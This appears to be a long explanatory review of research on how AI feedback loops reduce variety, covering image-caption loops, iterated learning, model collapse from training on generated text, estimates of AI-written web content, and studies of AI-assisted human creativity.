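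## Image and caption models left to feed each other

Models that give similar answers separately might produce even less variety when each takes the other's output as input. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested this in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* by connecting a model that draws pictures to one that describes them. They report that all runs ended in "nearly identical visuals", which they call "visual elevator music". A month later the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal cited the result as evidence that culture is already stagnating. Neither model was retrained during the experiment, so any narrowing came from repetition.

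### A hundred rounds of pictures and captions

The experiment worked as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.2, wrote scene descriptions of at most 30 words. A program repeatedly replaced the least unusual description with a more unusual one, until it had a varied set of 100.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, turned a description into a picture.
3. A captioning model, LLaVA, described the picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words.
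4. That caption became the generator's next prompt, and steps 2 and 3 repeated for 100 rounds.

After the first picture, neither model received the original description. The researchers ran each of the 100 descriptions at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs. Temperature controls how much chance goes into the captioner's choice of words.

One run began with a prompt about a prime minister who studies strategy documents and tries to win public support for a fragile peace deal while military action looms. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that the first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint. The 34th showed a classical library, and the 100th showed a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and curtains but no people.

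Much of that story was bound to be lost in the first round, because a picture can show a man with documents but not that he is trying to sell a peace deal. Another starting description involved a forgotten language waiting for a reader. Hintze says he expected the pictures to stay fairly consistent, and asks how hard it can be to keep generating a mountain with a village on it. Such a scene would have tested the models more fairly than the descriptions he has published.

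The researchers measured drift by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. After 100 rounds, captions were about 0.85 from their starting point at low temperatures and almost 0.87 at high ones. Two different starting descriptions were 0.90 apart on average, so by the end a run had lost nearly all connection with its beginning. This comparison is rough because the researchers left the initial step out of their analysis. The distance between one caption and the next settled after about 20 rounds, at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

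These figures show that runs move away from their starting points, but not that they converge. The obvious test is to compare the average distance among the final captions with the 0.90 among the starting descriptions, but the article doesn't give the average for the final captions.

### Twelve themes

Instead, Hintze and his co-authors sorted the 700 final captions with k-means clustering, which divides data into a number of groups the user chooses. They chose the number with the elbow method, which involves trying one group, then two, then three, and looking for the point where adding another group stops making the groups much tighter.

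This method finds groups even where none exist. If 700 points are spaced evenly along a line, splitting them into two groups cuts the average squared distance from a group's centre to 25% of its original value. Three groups cut it to 11%, four to 6% and five to 4%. The curve bends at about three, although the points have no clusters.

For the final captions from all temperatures together, the bend came at 12 groups, but when the researchers analysed each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20. They interpret the lower combined number as a sign that runs at different temperatures end up in the same places. Overlap would explain why seven temperatures don't add up to 100 or more groups, but not why the total is lower than for any single temperature, since adding captions does not make real groups disappear. The figure of 12 therefore probably reflects the method more than the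 number of destinations. Running the same analysis on the starting descriptions would have given a baseline.

Even at face value, the 12 themes are not "nearly identical", since they include sports, food, stormy lighthouses, cities at night, and animals in dramatic light. Some narrowing does seem to have occurred, because four of the 12 are grand or formal interiors. A bridge, a lone tree and a room with three tall windows also recur among the 100 final pictures at one temperature, which is hard to explain if the runs had simply drifted in different directions. How much variety was lost is unknown.

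The instructions may have contributed, because the captioner had to be vivid and artistic 100 times in a row, which could turn a picture of any coast into one of a lighthouse in a storm. The news articles that GPT-3.5 rewrote for Hammond and colleagues had a similar problem. Hintze and his co-authors also tried longer captions, but could not compare embeddings of short and long texts.

To check whether the result depended on their choice of models, the researchers paired four image generators with four captioners and ran each of the 16 pairs 40 times. Recurring motifs appeared again. The captioner explained 13.6% of the variance in drift, the generator 0.2%, and particular combinations of the two 0.8%. The starting descriptions and chance account for the remaining 85% or so.

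Drift here means the change from one caption to the next, so the percentages measure how much the text changes per round and do not show that the captioner decides where a loop ends up. The captioner also writes the text that the researchers measured, so one that tends to vary its wording would produce more drift even if the pictures stayed the same. The models were small, and the 16 pairs amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests because at least two of the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion and most of the captioners were variants of LLaVA.

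A few runs went on for 1,000 rounds. Their pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, but some suddenly switched to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. A motif that seems settled at round 100, such as a lighthouse, may therefore still change. The researchers did not analyse these runs systematically.

### Why chains forget where they began

A loop can forget its start without any single large error. Suppose that in each round, a picture with a person in it has a 5% chance of losing the person, and an empty scene has a 1% chance of gaining one. If x is the share of pictures with people, the next round's share is

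0.95x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.94x + 0.01.

The share of runs with a person settles at one-sixth, or about 17%, whether every run begins with a person or none does. After 100 rounds the starting share has almost no influence, since 0.94¹⁰⁰ is about 0.002. Small imbalances between what the models drop and what they add are enough to determine the outcome.

Something similar happens when people pass material to one another. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which each person reproduced a story or drawing from the previous person's version, as in the children's game of telephone. The material became simpler and closer to what the participants already expected. In a 2007 study that Hintze and colleagues cite, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky had people learn a mathematical relationship from examples produced by the person before them. The chains tended towards a rising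 straight line, whatever relationship they started with.

The theory behind this is called iterated learning. Suppose each learner begins with the same expectations, p(h), about which hypothesis h is true, sees data d from the previous learner, and then adopts a hypothesis with probability p(h | d). If the previous learner's hypothesis h′ already follows p, the next learner's follows

Σ_d p(h | d) Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′) = Σ_d p(h | d) p(d) = p(h).

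Once the distribution of answers matches the learners' expectations, p, it stays there, and under fairly mild conditions a chain approaches p from any starting point. Because p is a distribution over possible answers, different chains can end with different ones. If learners consider rising relationships 80% likely, about 80% of chains will end with one. Results can therefore still vary widely after all the starting information is lost, as long as the learners' expectations are varied.

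Forgetting and narrowing are different, and the picture experiment measured forgetting much better than narrowing. Hintze and his co-authors write that diversity "collapses entirely" in AI loops, unlike in human transmission. But they did not have people do the same task, and nobody knows how varied the pictures would be after 100 rounds of human drawing and captioning.

### Other models, and loops made of text

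Stronger systems lose content too. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 repeatedly describe and redraw scenes of two ordinary things side by side. They tested 400 pairs, with three runs of five rounds for each. In 246 pairs, the two things failed to appear together at least once. A single thing on its own disappeared or changed in 26.4% of runs. These scenes are far easier to draw than a peace deal, so difficult prompts can't fully explain the losses.

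The pairs that survived best with OpenAI's models also tended to survive with systems from StepFun and Alibaba (correlations of about 0.5). That could mean the systems share preferences, or that some pairs are hard for any model to draw. Drift can also happen without captions. Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* describes a user who asked ChatGPT 101 times for an exact replica of a photo of the actor Dwayne Johnson and ended up with an image that resembled modern art.

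*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) shows how quickly a loop can settle. Consecutive pictures generally had a similarity above 0.75 from the second round on. This figure compares neighbouring pictures within a run, not the final pictures of different runs.

Text-only chains have the most detailed measurements. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave 20 human texts to chains of 50 agents that all ran on the same model, for six models in turn. The agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each of four properties (toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length), the researchers fitted a line,

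final value = I + s × initial value.

If I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, texts that start at 0 and 1 end at 0.4 and 0.6. Another 50 steps would bring them to 0.48 and 0.52. They approach I/(1 − s), or 0.5, which the researchers call an attractor with a strength of 1 − s, or 0.8.

Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. GPT-4o mini and the larger of two Llama models had weaker attractors than several of the others, so results from Stable Diffusion and LLaVA may not hold for newer systems. Raising the temperature of one Llama model, which makes its output more random, strengthened the attractors for the two more constrained tasks, perhaps because it gave the agents more room to depart from the text.

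Strength has the same limitation as distance from the start. If the final values are unrelated to the initial ones, s is 0 and the attractor has the maximum strength of 1, even if the final texts are spread over the whole range. Toxicity narrowed to a peak near zero, which most people would welcome, but positivity kept much of its original spread when the agents only rephrased. Texts can also tell different stories while matching on all four properties. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that sentence variety can rise when a fixed model reprocesses its own output.

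The chains are evidence that testing an agent once can mislead. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B was less toxic than the small Llama model after one step, but after nine steps the Llama model was much less toxic.

Different models seem to move in different directions as they converse. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents, running on models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1, debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both agents ran on the same model, the conversations began alike and then grew more typical of that model. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

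To show that the regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points. They note that the ratio is above 1 for every model, but it can't be below 1 because the numerator includes that spread. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The plotted paths are better evidence, and they suggest that a network of varied models would not converge on one style by itself, though an influential model could draw the others towards its own.

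### When a person takes part

Nobody chose among the pictures in Hintze's loop, and even a simple choice could change the result. In the example with the 5% chance of losing the person, the person is almost certain to disappear within 100 rounds. Suppose instead that the generator makes four pictures each round, each with an independent 5% chance of omitting the person, and that somebody always picks one that keeps the person. The person then disappears only if all four pictures in a round omit the person, and the chance of that happening within 100 rounds is about 0.06%. Somebody who always picked the prettiest room would instead speed up the drift.

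*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with stories. Participants on a 5 × 5 grid chose a neighbour's story, rewrote it and passed it on, for 25 rounds. Every network began with the same story about a man called John, his lost key and his cat. When GPT-4o filled every position, the stories became somewhat less varied over time, from a varied start, and many turned to dreams and the cosmos. When people filled every position, the stories stayed close to John and his key. The network that mixed people and GPT-4o produced the most varied stories by the end, although they had varied little at first.

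That result is encouraging but uncertain, because the paper's totals of 879 people and 996 calls to GPT-4o are just enough for one network of each kind. An early story that happened to catch on could have affected everything after it. The totals also imply that people made up about 41% of the mixed network, rather than the half reported in the paper.

In a later study, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied which job people did in writing a story. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, and GPT-4 Turbo did every job except the one given to people. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between final stories written from the same prompt.

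| People's job in the chain | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Review | 0.21 |
| Write the draft | 0.28 |
| Plan | 0.36 |
| Revise | 0.40 |

Chains without people averaged 0.19 across all versions of their stories, and chains with only people averaged 0.53. (One sentence in the paper attributes the 0.40 to reviewing, apparently by mistake, since the paper also gives reviewing the lowest score.) Commenting on the stories barely increased variety, because GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the comments. Revising increased it most, but revisers worked on each story twice and planners only once, and no model edited the text after the revisers. Human plans kept most of their effect through five more steps by the model, and raters found those stories about as creative as those by GPT-4 Turbo alone.

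The diversity of the all-AI stories rose slightly, by 0.02, as the model revised them, while that of the all-human stories fell by 0.11. This fits the theory of iterated learning better than a general law of collapse. Hintze's runs began with 100 deliberately different scenes, so they had more diversity to lose than GPT-4 Turbo's stories, whose first drafts were already similar.

### Elgammal's case for stagnation

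Elgammal, who directs the Art & AI Lab at Rutgers University, made his argument in an essay that Fortune republished as *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026). He concedes that most people never run such loops, but sees the experiment as a way to diagnose what the systems preserve when nobody intervenes. The table lists the steps of his argument.

| Step | Support from the picture experiment |
|---|---|
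| Without people or retraining, loops lose their original content and drift to familiar themes. | Good for the models tested, though the loss of variety has no measured size. |
| This reveals how the systems behave by default. | Partial, because the short captions and the "artistic" instruction also had an effect. |
| Much of today's culture passes repeatedly through such conversions. | None. |
| People who write prompts and select results do not remove the pull towards the average. | None, since no person took part after the start. |
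| Cultural stagnation is "already happening". | None, since the experiment did not examine culture over time. |

For the third step, Elgammal says that new web articles are now more likely to come from AI than from people, and that software constantly summarises, ranks and regenerates content. But an article that a model writes once has been through one round, not 100. In the example with the 5% loss, one round would remove one person in 20. To support this step, researchers would need to measure how many times a typical picture or text passes through a model before people see it.

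Elgammal ends the essay by declaring that stagnation has arrived, which also conflicts with his earlier statement that it is not inevitable but is a real risk if the systems keep operating as they do now. His evidence from outside the laboratory is a study that found AI-written lesson plans conventional and uninspiring. That finding concerns the quality of the plans and doesn't show that teaching has become less varied.

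He is more convincing when he says that outputs can become generic without retraining, and that an image loses details when a person or a machine describes it. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) separates the novelty of a single work from the diversity of a whole population of works, a distinction his essay blurs. A picture of a red sitting room can be bland without making the world's pictures more alike, and 1,000 striking pictures can still closely resemble one another.

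Elgammal wants developers to reward systems for departing from the norm. Hintze's experiment includes a small demonstration that this can work. Its starting descriptions came from a loop with no person involved, in which a language model wrote descriptions and software kept those least like the rest. This selection raised the average distance between a description and its ten nearest neighbours from 0.63 to 0.75 over 2,000 rounds.

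## Training models on text that models wrote

Pictures and captions can lose content in a loop even if nobody retrains the models. Training creates another loop, in which developers train language models on text from the web, people publish what those models write, and later models learn from it. The best-known warning about this loop is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

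### How copying loses information

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error, which can build up from one generation to the next:

- Statistical approximation error: a finite sample leaves things out by chance.
- Functional expressivity error: the model is too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve has to represent two separate groups.
- Functional approximation error: the training procedure doesn't find the best version of the model.

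The first is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a word occurs only once in a text of 10,000 words. A model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly then writes 10,000 new words. The chance that the rare word is missing from the new text is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, a model trained only on the new text can't learn it. A word that occurred ten times in the original text has less than a 0.01% chance of being missing.

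Variety can shrink in a similar way. Take n numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The fitted mean is their average x̄, and the fitted variance is the average of (xᵢ − x̄)². The numbers are closer to their own average than to the true mean, because

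Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

On average, the first term on the right is nσ² and the second is σ². Dividing the difference by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². If each round draws n new numbers from the latest curve and discards the old ones, the expected variance after t rounds is (1 − 1/n)ᵗσ². After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance remains if n = 100, and 99% remains if n = 10,000.

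The average variance is higher than that of a typical chain, because a few chains become more varied by chance and raise the average. With n = 100, half of all chains keep less than about 13% of their variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove a related theorem with a different variance estimate, which doesn't shrink on average. Even with that estimate, a chain's variance falls to zero with probability 1.

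The frequency of extreme values falls most. If the variance falls to 37% of its original level and the mean doesn't change, the chance of a value at least three original standard deviations from the mean drops from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Large samples slow model collapse considerably. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a word that occurs only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the text is, so a large sample protects common material much better than the rarest.

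### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely words.

The model then read each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the articles and wrote the next 64. The next generation trained on these continuations, wrote its own, and so on. The first model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with muddled facts about churches. The ninth generation after it continued the same passage by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

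Average performance declined less dramatically than the jackrabbit example might suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues read an earlier version of the study as showing that perplexity rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.

The experiment also gives only partial support to the claim that rare cases disappear first. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would never have produced, such as the jackrabbits. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore think the result shows invented material rather than the loss of rare data. Beam search, the method used to generate the text, may also have contributed, because it looks for highly probable sequences and so favours common phrases even before any retraining.

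### Keeping the old data

In the main version of this experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it, whereas on the web new text is added to the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it and found that errors stay bounded if the old data are kept.

Linear regression shows why. Suppose the true relationship is y = x·w* + noise, where x has d features and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T real data points. It produces T new values of y for the same x, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model is trained on these values. Let ŵₙ be the estimate of model n and eₙ the error that the noise in batch n alone would cause.

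If each batch replaces the last, then ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ, so every new error remains at full size. If the batches accumulate, the new one makes up only 1/n of the data, and

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

The test error is the expected squared distance from w*, so batch i adds only 1/i² as much as it would under replacement. With C = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the totals after n models are

- replacement: C × n,
- accumulation: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds C × π²/6, or about 1.64C.

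For example, with ten features, 111 data points per batch and a noise variance of 1, C is 0.1. The 100th model would then have the following error.

| Training data for the 100th model | Test error |
|---|---|
| One batch from the 99th model | 10 |
| 100 batches, all from the 99th model, with earlier rounds growing in the same way | 0.52 |
| The real batch and one batch from each of the 99 earlier models | 0.16 |
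| 100 real batches | 0.001 |

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded even when only 1% of the data is real, but this does not make generated data a good substitute for real data. Adding 99 generated batches to one real batch raises the model's error from 0.1 to 0.16, while adding 99 real batches would cut it by a factor of about 100.

Keeping the old numbers also slows the loss of variance in the normal distribution. Round t then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²) instead of 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, about 98% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, compared with 37% when new numbers replace the old ones.

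Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The table shows the loss on test stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
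| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, at a low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Accumulation did better in every case, and not just because it provided more data. When the researchers gave the 9-million-parameter model an equally large collection of purely generated stories, its loss still rose to 2.18. The small improvements under accumulation may come from later models training for more steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the test can't show whether the method preserves the variety of human writing.

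Results for molecules were similar, but those for pictures of faces were less reassuring. The image models' error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and the faces they generated no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, the kind of rare detail that Shumailov and colleagues warned would be lost.

A steady preference for common material could cause such losses even without runaway error. Suppose every model uses a rare phrase 10% less often than its training data does. If each batch of text replaces the last, the phrase falls to 35% of its original frequency after ten rounds. If equal batches accumulate instead, it falls to 81% and keeps declining. New human writing also remains necessary because old text doesn't contain people's latest ideas. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes regularly adding real data as another established way to prevent collapse.

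### A dispute partly about words

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern growing error: a catastrophic increase, any increase at all, or an increase without limit. Four others concern the disappearance of variety, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented data. The eighth concerns a change in how much a model improves with more data.

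The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. One image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because they counted any increase. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who looked for unlimited growth, saw the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. The regression example can also be read either way, because its error rises by up to 64% and then stops rising.

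Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, because developers keep old data and use more and better data over time. They do expect models to lose rare cases and some whole categories, though they can't say how many or how fast. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the position paper is partly a defence of their own earlier result. The group concedes, however, that researchers have not established how accumulation affects variety. Nor has anyone proved that error stabilises in the realistic case, where developers train on a sample of the accumulated data, although it seems to.

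Larger models may not solve the problem. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which enlarging the model and its training data can make collapse worse. The paper presents variety among models as a remedy, but this would help less if models from different companies already write alike.

### How much of the web AI writes

The web is still far from the conditions in these experiments. In the accumulation test, half the data is synthetic by the second generation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that about 24% of web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study from August, found only 10% a month earlier. Both studies used web pages archived by Common Crawl, which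 is also a major source of training data.

| Study | Sample | Detection | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English, corrected for errors | 24% of all pages, 33% of English-only pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% of English pages |

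Corrections can make a large difference. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of human pages, and the true share of AI pages is p, it flags f = ps + e(1 − p) of all pages. Solving for p gives

p = (f − e)/(s − e).

At the setting Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram detected 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts in tests. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web had hardly any AI text. At these rates, if it flagged 25% of pages today, the true share of AI-generated pages would be about 30%. The researchers' model is more elaborate, with separate error rates for different kinds of pages.

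At Pew's stricter setting, the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, so it probably also missed more AI text. By the formula, if the detector caught about 28% of AI pages, Pew's 10% would match the other study's 33% for English-only pages. Neither study tested what share it caught, and the two also selected pages differently.

The 24% estimate has a narrow credible interval, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but the interval depends on assumptions about the detectors. In the fitted model, Binoculars did little better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English AI text in a test with models from around 2023, and Visokay and colleagues treat that figure as a minimum. If Open Pangram catches 70% instead, the estimate for non-English pages would fall from 17% to roughly 9%.

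AI text is much more common on new pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. But only 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample have such a date, according to Pew Research Center, or at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages from July.

Visokay and colleagues cite other estimates for new text. Dolezal and colleagues found AI involvement in about 35% of newly archived English pages by mid-2025. The company Graphite estimated that nearly half of new English articles were written mainly by AI, a share that changed little from early 2025 to early 2026. Russell and colleagues found AI use in only about 9% of articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Elgammal's claim that a new article is more likely to come from AI than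 from a person is at the high end of these estimates.

These figures don't show that the web has become less varied or less accurate. Pew's word counts give some evidence of reduced variety, but only in style. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes and words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", both became roughly twice as frequent between early 2023 and 2026. However, most of the rise in these words happened by the second half of 2023, when the detector flagged under 3% of .com pages. Since then, the words have become only about 21% more frequent, and em dashes 2.7 times as frequent.

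Even a lasting change in punctuation is weak evidence of a change in the range of ideas. A better test would compare pages on the same topics from before 2022 and from today, using embedding similarity to measure variety and human fact-checkers to assess accuracy. It should also separate AI pages from human ones, because human writing on the web may have changed for other reasons.

### What filtering can remove

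Developers can choose which web text they train on. They could give more weight to the best-connected sites, where AI text is less common (12%, compared with 28% on the least connected sites), and to .edu and .gov sites (about 6%). They can also keep using text from before 2022, which Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading companies already have.

A detector can remove some of the remaining AI text. Suppose a developer filters 1,000 English-only pages, of which 328 contain AI text. With Open Pangram's error rates, the filter removes 238 of those 328 pages and about 30 of the 672 human pages. About 12% of the pages left then contain AI text, down from 33%.

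The filter could also cause the loss of variety it was meant to prevent. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that combined English with another language, apparently because of features of the websites' templates. A developer who removed every flagged page would lose more than a quarter of the bilingual pages that people wrote.

Some researchers try to select or correct generated data instead of excluding it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) selects training data for image models by entropy, a measure of variety, and reports better images and generalisation. Another proposal is to edit existing human text, keeping much of the original. Schaeffer and colleagues object that its proof of bounded error requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion each generation, whereas in tests with GPT-2 the number fell only slightly. Accuracy checks can remove false statements,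 but they can't restore true ones that the model has lost.

### What agents add

A person who asks a chatbot for an article can reject a bad draft before publishing it. An agent that posts by itself removes this check, and its only reader may be another agent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues effectively tested this situation, because they put everything their models wrote into the next training set without human selection. Keeping the earlier data alongside the new text still held the language models' error down, so a lack of human selection doesn't by itself cause collapse.

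Agents could also increase the amount of generated text. In the rare-phrase example, the phrase kept 81% of its original frequency after ten rounds when all batches were the same size. It would keep only 60% if each new batch were as large as all the earlier text combined. Some of the proofs that error stays bounded assume that the output of AI text doesn't grow at an increasing rate.

The web surveys don't measure how much agents contribute. A detector classifies the words on a page, and the same words could come from an agent acting alone or from a person who pasted in a chatbot's answer. The surveys also exclude or under-represent pages behind logins. As a rough indication of scale, the 4.2 million Moltbook posts that De Marzo and colleagues collected would make up about 0.3% of the 1.6 billion pages with enough text in an average crawl, even if each post had its own page.

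Models from different developers can also learn from each other's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in a wide range of settings, a model collapses if its training data can be traced back to a model that has no stable source of information. A model that learns only from synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the data learned from stable sources. On the open web, however, a developer usually can't tell which model wrote a page or what that model learned from.

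Researchers could isolate the effect of agents' exchanges by training copies of one model on equal amounts of three kinds of text: drafts that people chose to publish, unselected drafts, and text that agents wrote in response to other agents. After several generations, they could test each copy on rare facts and compare the variety of its writing. If only the copies trained on agents' exchanges got worse, the cause would be the exchanges rather than the lack of human selection.

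## What happens to human writing and ideas when people use AI

If many people take ideas from the same few models, their work could become more alike even if no developer trains a model on that work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, reported that readers rated short stories written with AI ideas as better, but that the stories were more similar to one another. Most later experiments also found a loss of variety, though estimates of its size differ widely. Two studies with different designs found that people's ideas or decisions became more varied or more novel.

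### Eight-sentence stories

Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the UK without regard to writing experience. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly split them into three groups: 95 people wrote without AI, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. They could not copy and paste the ideas. About 88% of those who could ask for an idea did so at least once.

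Another 600 people then read six stories each and rated them on nine-point scales, without knowing which writers had received help. "Usefulness" covered how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

| Compared with writers without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

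The 8.1% gain in novelty is about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. Most of the benefit went to people who had scored low on a word test of creativity, while high scorers gained little. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ between the groups.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The increase in similarity was 10.7% of the range of scores among stories written without AI when writers had access to one AI idea, and 8.9% when they had access to up to five. These percentages are shares of that range, so they don't mean the stories were 10.7% or 8.9% more alike. The range is also a poor basis for comparison because it depends on just two extreme stories, and the effect could look larger or smaller compared with the typical spread.

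Writers with access to AI stayed fairly close to the ideas they received. Those ideas were probably similar for writers with the same topic, because they came from the same prompt to the same model, and models tend to give similar answers when asked the same thing again. This would make the writers' stories more alike.

### A gain for each writer, a loss for all

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from doing something that leaves everyone worse off when they all do it. Writers who get better ratings with AI have a reason to keep using it, and readers end up with a narrower range of stories.

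Whether this is a true dilemma depends on whom the sameness harms. Suppose ten writers share the same readers, and using AI makes a writer's story worth 0.3 points more. If each AI-assisted story also makes the collection duller, taking 0.05 points off all ten stories, a writer who starts using AI gains 0.25 points whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each gains 0.3 points and loses 0.5, ending up 0.2 points worse off than if none of them had used it.

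Now suppose that readers tire only of AI-assisted stories, so each one takes 0.05 points off every other assisted story and doesn't affect unassisted ones. The eighth writer to adopt AI would then gain 0.3 points and lose 0.35, so they would do better without it, and competition would preserve some variety.

The experiment can't distinguish these cases. Readers rated stories one at a time and never judged whether a collection of AI-assisted stories was dull. The writers also didn't see their ratings, so they didn't face the incentive that is supposed to drive the dilemma.

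### Later experiments and meta-analyses

The benefit to individual writers is less certain than this experiment suggests. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 studies with 2,798 participants. On average, people with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people without it (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). For creative writing alone, the estimate was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

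Their estimate for variety was much larger, a fall of 0.86 standard deviations, but it comes from only six comparisons in four studies with 1,017 participants. Two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Another appears to compare stories by people with stories by 60 models, which would not show how AI changes what people write.

The larger meta-analysis, de Rooij and Biskjaer's *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), found a smaller effect, an average increase in similarity of 0.33 standard deviations across 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. If the scores follow bell curves, there would be about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen assisted work is more similar to the rest of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted work is to the rest of its own. The chance would be 50% with no effect and about 73% with an effect of 0.86.

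The effect is also stronger when people look for ideas within set constraints than when the task is very open, according to *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026). *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the examples of improving public transport and finding creative uses for a paperclip.

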